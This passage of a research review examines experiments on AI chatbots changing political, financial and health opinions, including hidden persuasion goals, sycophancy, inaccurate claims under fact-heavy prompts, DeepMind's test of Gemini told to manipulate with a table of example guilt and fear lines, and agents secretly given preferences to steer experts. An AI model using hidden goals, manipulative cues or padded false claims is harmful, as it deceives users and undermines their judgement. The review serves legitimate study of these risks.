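Hewitt and colleagues also wanted to know whether these changes were good for the participants. They used deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. Four earlier polls had covered the same 65 proposals, so they compared the average change on each proposal after the chats with the average change after the polls.

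Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The travel group showed no such correlation, so merely using a chatbot didn't cause it. Hewitt and colleagues take the correlation as initial evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial.

The argument depends on whether the polls are a good standard. Their procedure is fair in ways that people of different politics could accept without agreeing on the right answer to each question. But experts choose the briefing material, and they can't be perfectly neutral. If the briefings and the models share a slant, the two sets of changes will correlate even though both are biased. The comparison also doesn't show how people were influenced, since someone can reach the same opinion through good reasons or through flattery.

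One result suggests the chats worked differently from the polls. Deliberation in the polls reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats left it about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason. A fellow citizen with opposing views will keep disagreeing, but a chatbot may adapt its case to each user, as GPT-4o did in the debates.

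The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated GPT-5 as less compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. Users' enjoyment was therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. The similarity eases the worry that one company's model has a peculiar slant, but if all six share a slant, asking a second chatbot would not correct it.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments asked different questions, mainly because their comparison groups did different things.

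| Experiment | Political steering | Comparison group | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| History summaries | None, liberal or conservative | Read Wikipedia | Two little-known events |
| Partisan chatbots | Liberal or conservative | Used the neutral version of the model | Little-known topics and a city budget |
| Debates | Against the user's view | Read an opposing statement | Familiar controversies |
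| Near-default chatbots | None | Chatted about travel | Policy proposals |

The partisan chatbot experiment best isolates what hidden steering adds to a conversation, while the experiment with near-default chatbots measures the effect of the whole conversation. The debates differ from both because their comparison group also received one-sided persuasion.

Familiarity with the subject probably matters too. Suppose a person's opinion of a strike depends on the share of known facts that favour the strikers. If they know four facts, two of them favourable, and read a summary with three favourable facts and one unfavourable, the favourable share rises from 50% to 5/8, or 62.5%. If they already know 46 facts, 23 of them favourable, the same summary raises the share only to 26/50, or 52%.

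Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell expected something like this. The researchers chose obscure events, and Karell thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because many people already hold firm views about the attacks.

In the budget task, the partisan chatbots changed how participants funded even familiar services like schools and police, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation. People may have firm views on whether education matters without a firm view on whether it should get 30% or 35% of a budget. How strongly a person feels about the exact question therefore probably matters more than how much they know about the general subject.

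The kind of conversation may matter too. In the debates, people had just written down their reasons when they faced an obvious opponent, which encouraged them to defend their position. In the budget task, 48% asked the chatbot for its opinion. People who treat a chatbot as an adviser have less reason to look for counterarguments. To test this, researchers would have to keep the chatbot, topic and slant the same and vary only whether participants expected advice or a debate.

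All four experiments measured opinions within the same session, so they can't show whether the effects last. Karell suggests that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot. That depends on how quickly each one fades. Suppose a weekly summary moves a reader by 2.5 points, always in the same direction, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next summary. The total levels off at 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 points. If only a tenth fades each week, it levels off at 2.5 / 0.1 = 25 points. The immediate effect is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to survey the same people again weeks later to learn how quickly it fades.

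## Chatbots told to persuade, and the accuracy of what they say

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested eight ways to instruct a chatbot to change people's minds and checked whether the chatbots' claims were true. Their three experiments, which *Science* published in December 2025, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues.

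Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The model argued for a side the researchers had chosen, using one of eight instructions picked at random. The basic instruction said only to be as persuasive as possible. Three others asked for facts and evidence, stories, or signs that other people agreed. One called for "deep canvassing", which meant drawing out the person's own views before arguing, and another for "moral reframing", which meant appealing to their values. Another borrowed techniques from parliamentary debates, and the last described all the strategies and let the model choose.

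Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points and the facts-and-evidence prompt by 10.6. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing comes from long conversations between people, so it may work poorly in a short chat with a machine.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), who reused the facts-and-evidence prompt, report in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that it also told the model to hide its aim. Participants saw the evidence but not the instruction to persuade them with it.

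### Separating the prompt from the model

Random assignment makes it easy to isolate a prompt's effect, but the effect of model size is harder to isolate because companies also train their large models differently. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took open models of many sizes and gave them all the same conversational training. To test the effect of further training, they compared versions of the same model. They trained one version to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations. Another used a reward model, a second model that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the person's mind most. To test personalisation, they gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments details such as age and party.

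| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training, same conversation training | +1.8 | Higher |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
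| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.3 against the basic prompt | −10 to −16 against the other prompts, for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |

Changing one instruction therefore had about the same effect as adding a reward model and a larger effect than a tenfold increase in computing power, and it costs far less than either.

The experiment measured only the benefit of giving a chatbot extra personal information, which was small. Adapting to the listener may still help, because even a chatbot without that information learns about people from their messages and can answer their particular objections. Other findings on tailoring conflict. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, while *Evaluating Language Models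 for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which messages matched to a psychological profile did better.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of this advantage may come from the amount of argument, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than 200 words.

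### Why asking for facts worked

The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). The prompts also changed the tone and structure of the conversation, so this pattern alone can't show that the additional claims made the conversations more persuasive.

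*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. It used the same strategy on ten UK policies and compared several AI models with people, including 56 elite debaters. The models out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points. The models also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

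The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. Under these limits, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Length, speed and the number of claims changed together, so the test still doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

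There are several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The first two are compatible with careful reasoning, but the third is a shortcut that someone writing a prompt can exploit.

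### What happened to accuracy

For the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version with web search scored each for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, the threshold for counting them as accurate.

With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. If a typical ordinary conversation with the newer GPT-4o contains 10 claims and a typical fact-heavy one contains 25, the first would have about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones, and the second about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. The prompt would then roughly double the number of accurate claims and more than quadruple the number of inaccurate ones.

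The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make information up, and this did not significantly change its persuasiveness, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

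A more likely explanation is that a model asked for many facts on one side of an issue runs out of those it can state reliably and adds claims that may be wrong. If so, the loss of accuracy should depend on the model. Among the open models with identical conversation training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the research, that greater persuasive power brings greater inaccuracy, is too general.

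Evidence from 2026 also suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. In late July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the facts-and-evidence prompt with a version of GPT-5.6. Without any disclosure, the model moved opinions by 12.6 points, on issues chosen because people had shifted strongly on them before. Across the whole experiment, it made nearly three times as many claims per message as the models in the *Science* experiments, and 95.7% of its claims were accurate by the same scoring method. The experiment had no other persuasion prompt for comparison, but because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the prompt can have lowered this model's accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points, far less than GPT-4o's drop.

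### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* on the same day, studied opinions of candidates in national elections. (A different Lin searched for hidden prompts in manuscripts.) According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-focused while arguing for one candidate. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

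In the United States, more than 2,000 adults talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Rand told Scientific American that the effect wasn't huge but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points. Americans probably had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had of their own candidates, which would fit earlier experiments that found smaller effects on familiar subjects.

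Arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities. But some of the factual claims were wrong, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". Two campaigns could therefore give their chatbots the same honest instructions and still expose voters to different amounts of false information.

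### How long the effects last

A month after one of the *Science* experiments, participants who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36–42% of the original shift. Vargiu and Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained after a month.

The debater experiments had a much longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

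These figures suggest that most of the shift fades quickly, but the fading then slows down and a small part can last. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months, whereas about 14% of the AI models' effect lasted at least that long. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to ask people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by as much as 19.7 percentage points. Providing information again changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that it led people to sign or give. The prompt that best changes someone's opinion may therefore not be the best at getting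 them to act.

### Detail and confidence

Conversations with many facts differ from others in many ways. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, instead varied single written answers. They asked 304 Americans to judge 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading an AI's answer. A brief answer had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, and a detailed answer had at least two of each. The tone of the answers was also either hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

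Detailed answers moved beliefs 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. A neutral tone, which simply stated the answer, moved them 5.8 points further than a hedged tone, and an emphatic tone, which sounded very sure, moved them 3.4 points further. Only the neutral tone made people more likely to switch sides. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model wrote without hedging by default, so a company wouldn't need to add any instruction to get the most persuasive of the three tones.

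Participants said detailed answers influenced them only slightly more than brief ones, with average ratings of 62 and 59 out of 100. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. On the opinions, the AI supported or opposed the participant's view at random, and the same kind of answer raised agreement with the AI from 50% to 65%.

### Many facts as a sign of knowledge

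People have good reason to trust someone who can give details. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who have studied a subject can give ten specific figures about it on request, but only 10% of other people can. Those who have studied it are then eight times as likely to be able to give ten figures. A chatbot prompted to use facts and evidence will produce ten figures for whichever side the prompt assigns, whether or not it knows the subject. Users therefore can't tell from the number of figures whether the model knows the subject or whether its side is right.

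Participants in the debater experiments mostly couldn't recognize the false figures. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also reported learning as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were initially 95% confident, on average, in their answers to certain questions. After an AI assistant argued for a wrong answer, they agreed with it 29% of the time. They agreed 42% of the time when they could talk with the assistant and 17% when they saw only a fixed hint.

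It can still be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a lot of evidence. Offering evidence isn't manipulation in itself, because people can reason about it. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal democracy in which people yield to the "unforced force of the better argument", provided they can consider reliable information about many positions. Accurate information can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), a large volume of accurate, balanced facts made Republicans more likely to believe that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, and the change lasted. Earlier attempts to do this with facts had failed.

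To test whether persuasion follows the evidence, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when prompted to argue for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when prompted to argue against one. The difference in size between the two effects wasn't significant, so the truth gave the model no clear advantage.

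The researchers then added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue in favour, the model didn't really make the case, and often argued against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to support them and allowed to invent evidence. A single sentence in a prompt, or a company's training, can therefore give true conclusions an advantage that users' own judgement did not give them.

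The remaining 4.6 points are harder to remove. Only 5.9% of the claims in those conversations were clearly false, and even the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by about 5 points. Rand says in a press release published by AIhub that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The model could do this by choosing which facts to include, as in the slanted history summaries.

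## Google DeepMind's test of prompts that ask for manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers prompted one of the company's models, Gemini 3 Pro, to manipulate people. The researchers then measured whether the people who talked to it changed their minds or gave up money. The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and each covered public policy, finance or health.

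The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups talked to Gemini, which had a secret goal of winning them over to one side. For one of these groups, the system prompt also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, it gave no tactics and told Gemini not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group read information cards. The researchers call the two AI conditions "explicit" and "non-explicit steering", but "told to manipulate" and "given only a goal" are clearer names, because participants could see neither prompt and the steering was therefore hidden in both.

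### Manipulation, persuasion and two kinds of harm

The researchers define rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence while being open about the goal and letting the person think it over. Manipulation can exploit a bias or misrepresent information. Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), contrasts a model that gives someone the facts they need for a healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a bad decision.

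An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever they decide. Outcome harm is what results from the decision, such as lost money.

If an adviser honestly explains the case for a fund, and the client invests and loses half their savings, the client suffers outcome harm but no process harm. An adviser who frightens a client into buying a fund does process harm, even if the client makes money. On this view, even a failed attempt at manipulation does process harm, because the manipulator tries to undermine the person's judgement.

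The DeepMind researchers estimated process harm by counting manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies, and outcome harm by measuring changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. The researchers couldn't ethically cause them serious harm, so the second measure shows influence that might be harmful in other circumstances.

### Eight manipulative cues

The researchers call the tactics "cues" and chose eight after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below are invented and concern police use of live facial recognition, one of the policies in the experiment.

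| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the person feel they are acting badly | "If you oppose this, the next missing child is on your conscience." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "Without these cameras, no station will be safe." |
| Othering and maligning | Attributes bad traits to a group or blames it unfairly | "Only people with something to hide object." |
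| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people, institutions or the media | "The papers won't tell you the truth about this." |
| Doubt in one's own perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You can't rely on your instincts here." |
| False promise | Offers a reward that is unlikely to materialise | "Support this and crime on your street will end." |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow a group's norms | "Your neighbours all agree. Why don't you?" |
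| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | "You have to decide today." |

Another language model judged every reply Gemini wrote in the policy experiments. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

These rates are per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time (1 − 0.697⁵) when Gemini was told to manipulate, and 37% of the time (1 − 0.912⁵) when it was given only a goal. The true figures for five replies would be lower if the cues were concentrated in a few conversations.

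The 8.8% shows that Gemini sometimes used these tactics without being asked to. To check whether the goal was responsible, the researchers also tested Gemini without one, but only in simulated conversations where a second model played the participant. There, Gemini used cues in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate, 22.3% when given only a goal, and 1.9% when asked just to help the user decide. A goal therefore seems to make manipulative tactics much more common, even when the model is also told not to deceive. The rates may differ for real users, since Gemini used more cues in the simulations than with people.

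The judge was reliable on obvious cases but not on difficult ones. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters was only 57.3%. On a small sample of these replies, experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople, but agreement was very low in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.05 between the experts and laypeople.

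The 1.9% rate in the simulations suggests that the judge rarely mistakes ordinary advice for manipulation. It may be less reliable at distinguishing exaggerated warnings from forceful but fair ones, and a model that argues for one side is likely to produce both. Such errors probably don't explain the difference between 30.3% and 8.8%, but neither figure is precise.

### How the researchers measured beliefs and decisions

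Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after talking to Gemini or reading the cards. They could then act on it, once in principle and once with money.

In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as ending a tax break for private schools in the UK or replacing farm subsidies with cash payments in India. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and invest an extra bonus of about a dollar in their chosen strategy.

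In the health experiments, participants chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleep tablet, for example, worked within 20 minutes for most people but left 30% of users groggy the next morning. The other took at least an hour to work but had few side effects. Participants could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

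The researchers sorted changes of belief into two types. If a participant initially disagreed with the side that Gemini or the cards favoured, the belief "flipped" when the rating crossed 50. If the participant already agreed or began at exactly 50, the belief was "strengthened" when the rating moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. These cut-offs discard information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 60 to 79 doesn't count.

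The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 50 out of 100 people change their minds after a chat, and 20 out of 100 do after reading cards. The odds of changing are 50/50 = 1 after the chat and 20/80 = 0.25 after the cards, so the odds ratio is 1 / 0.25 = 4. The chat group is two and a half times as likely to change, not four times, because the probabilities are 50% and 20%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that more people changed their minds after the cards.

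### What changed in each subject

The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts, and, in brackets, the odds ratio relative to the cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Given only a goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53)* | 49% (4.76)* |
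| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05)* | 65% (3.44)* |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38)* | 62% (1.52)* |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39)* | 56% (1.46)* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83)* | 49% (2.10)* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73)* | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)* |
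| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini had its largest advantage over the cards in finance and also did better on policy, where it made people more willing to sign a petition. 39% signed when Gemini was given only a goal and 40% when it was told to manipulate, compared with 34% after the cards. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often people requested a financial or health adviser.

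Telling Gemini to manipulate usually made no detectable difference. The test compared the AI groups on four measures in each of the three subjects, and only three of the twelve comparisons were significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and strengthened and flipped beliefs in health. None of the policy comparisons was significant, although Gemini used cues more than three times as often in those conversations when told to.

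But the tactics may still have had a modest effect. The group assigned to the manipulative prompt had the higher percentage in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only by a fraction of a point. For flipped beliefs about policy, the difference was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to 9. Most of the overall effect was present without manipulation. A model given only a goal can still offer facts and arguments, which were persuasive in earlier experiments.

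An earlier, smaller test produced a similar result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK in which Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. The company concluded that the model hadn't reached its threshold for dangerous manipulation. That threshold depends on severely harmful outcomes, so a model could use manipulative tactics much more often without reaching it.

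### Fear and guilt went with less change

The researchers also checked which cues appeared in the policy conversations where people moved towards Gemini's side. People changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations with othering or doubt about the environment.

This is weak evidence that frightening people backfires. The researchers didn't randomly assign individual cues, and Gemini may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. In that case, resistance would explain both the cue and the lack of change. The researchers also tested several cues against several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

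A better test would randomly assign participants to models that are each allowed to use only one manipulation tactic, such as appeals to fear or othering.

### Why the health result ran the other way

When Gemini was given only a goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement (50% against 58%). King describes health as the subject where the AI was least effective at manipulation.

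Gemini had a smaller advantage over the cards in health than in finance, but the health cards were unusually effective. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The health cards looked like focus-group reviews, with titles such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), yet its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. Gemini may still have been less persuasive in health, where flipped beliefs were less common, but the odds ratios exaggerate the difference.

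When Gemini had only a goal, participants also found it less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other topics. They rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 on average for health, compared with 3.9 for finance and 4.3 for policy. The researchers suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made Gemini stick closely to the information in its prompt.

The fictitious supplements may have made this worse. A model that mustn't invent anything can do little more than repeat the description of a product that doesn't exist. The funds were fictitious too, but Gemini could draw on general knowledge about investing, and the policies were real. The manipulative prompt could have helped in health just by giving the model more to say.

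### What the experiment can't separate

In the policy experiments, the cards gave six arguments for the same side. In the other two subjects, they gave three points for one option and three against the other. The comparison group therefore also received one-sided persuasion, as in the debates with GPT-4o, so the odds ratios probably understate the total effect of talking to Gemini.

The comparison also can't show what the secret goal added to an ordinary conversation, because the experiment had no equivalent of Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot.

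Comparing the two AI groups doesn't isolate the effect of the manipulative tactics either, because one prompt asked for the tactics and the other forbade making up facts and deceiving people. Where the manipulative prompt did better, the cause could have been the tactics, made-up facts or both. Testing four prompts would separate these causes: one with only the request for manipulation, one with only the rule against deceit, one with both and one with neither.

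Participants had no earlier opinions about the fictitious products and couldn't leave the browser window to check any claims. Both probably made them easier to influence than they would be when choosing a real fund or supplement. This fits the earlier evidence that people change their views more on unfamiliar subjects.

Some of the behaviour the researchers measured wasn't clearly against participants' interests. A participant who invested a £1 bonus could end up with £2, £1 or 50p. If these outcomes were equally likely, investing would be a sensible choice, returning £1.17 on average. Asking for a professional adviser could even protect someone from a chatbot's bad advice.

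Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. These comparisons combined the AI groups with the people who read cards, so they show that people in India changed their beliefs or committed money at different rates overall, but not whether they were more or less susceptible to AI. The policies also varied by country, which could explain some of the differences.

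### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In the cue counts, a reply is classed as manipulative only if it contains one of the eight tactics. But the study's definition of rational persuasion requires an open goal, and Gemini's goal was secret under both prompts, so even a reply that used only facts wasn't fully rational persuasion. Whether such a reply was manipulation depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which philosophers disagree about.

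Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is always hidden. When someone openly gives us reasons, or even threatens us, we know what is happening and can take it into account. A hidden influence steers our decision without giving us that chance. They imagine friends who want someone to drink less and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. The articles are accurate and the person makes a better decision, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because the friends secretly influenced the decision.

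The main objection is that some manipulation seems to be done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips but still commonly call them manipulative. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk discusses a father who tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing and still cancel the trip out of guilt.

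Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip still makes their own decision. On their view, if the person could have resisted, they acted on a bad reason, and if they couldn't, the other person coerced them. This keeps the categories distinct but excludes a very common use of the word "manipulation". It also seems odd to say that the father stops being manipulative once his daughter recognises what he is doing.

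Klenk also uses that last point to argue that manipulation doesn't have to stay hidden. Suppose a car salesman secretly plays on a customer's pride to try to sell a more expensive car, and the customer notices. If manipulation had to stay hidden, the salesman wouldn't have manipulated anyone, although he did the same thing he would have done to a less attentive customer. Klenk thinks this requirement wrongly makes victims responsible for preventing manipulation, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

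This argument is less convincing than the guilt trip. A defender of the hidden view can say that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed, and that people deserve blame for trying, just as we can blame a fraudster whose fraud fails.

On Klenk's own definition, people act manipulatively if they try to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons that person has to do so. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", because "careless" wrongly suggests that manipulators are lazy. On this definition, the father manipulates his daughter if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her a real reason to stay at home. He could manipulate her openly, and even with good intentions.

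### Applying the two views to the goal-only prompt

Giving Gemini only a goal probably counts as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' view, even when every statement it made was true. Participants could read the arguments, but nobody told them that the model had been prompted to persuade them to take a particular side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, defended by Radim Belohrad, in which only the influencer's intention has to be hidden. The goal-only prompt fits this view even better.

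Many participants apparently didn't guess Gemini's goal, even though its arguments all favoured one side. When Gemini had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, participants rated the statement that it had given a "balanced and objective perspective" at 3.7 out of 5 on average for policy and 3.6 for finance. When it had been told to manipulate, the average was 3.5 for both, so it still seemed fairly balanced. In health, where Gemini was less persuasive, the average ratings for the two conditions were 2.5 and 2.6.

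Whether the prompt was manipulative is less certain on Klenk's view. Whoever wrote it ruled out lies, which shows some concern for the truth. But the researchers assigned Gemini's side at random, and an instruction to win someone over doesn't require the model to reveal the considerations that matter to that person. A model could follow the prompt by choosing true but unimportant facts and leaving out the main objection. If the prompt's author didn't care whether it did this, the prompt was manipulative on Klenk's view too. It would be different if the prompt told Gemini to argue only with reasons that applied to the participant.

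The two views disagree more sharply about the effect of disclosure. Suppose a notice above the chat said that the chatbot was trying to sell the risky fund and would use fear and guilt to do it. In Susser and colleagues' view, a user who read and understood the notice would no longer be manipulated by those tactics. In Klenk's view, the company would still be manipulating the user, because the notice wouldn't change how the chatbot argued.

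## Experts whose AI agent was secretly given a preference

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were members of the public, often discussing subjects they knew little about. Professionals doing their own kind of work might be harder to steer. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, as well as answering questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

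Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Causal inference uses data to work out what effect something had. Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service would need to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth extending, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

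Participants worked with the agent for about an hour, then submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation. The researchers had secretly given the agent a preference on five of the decisions in the task.

### Five decisions with two defensible answers

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
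|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

The choice of measure matters because, for example, advice to use more fertiliser could raise yield per hectare without raising yield per dollar spent.

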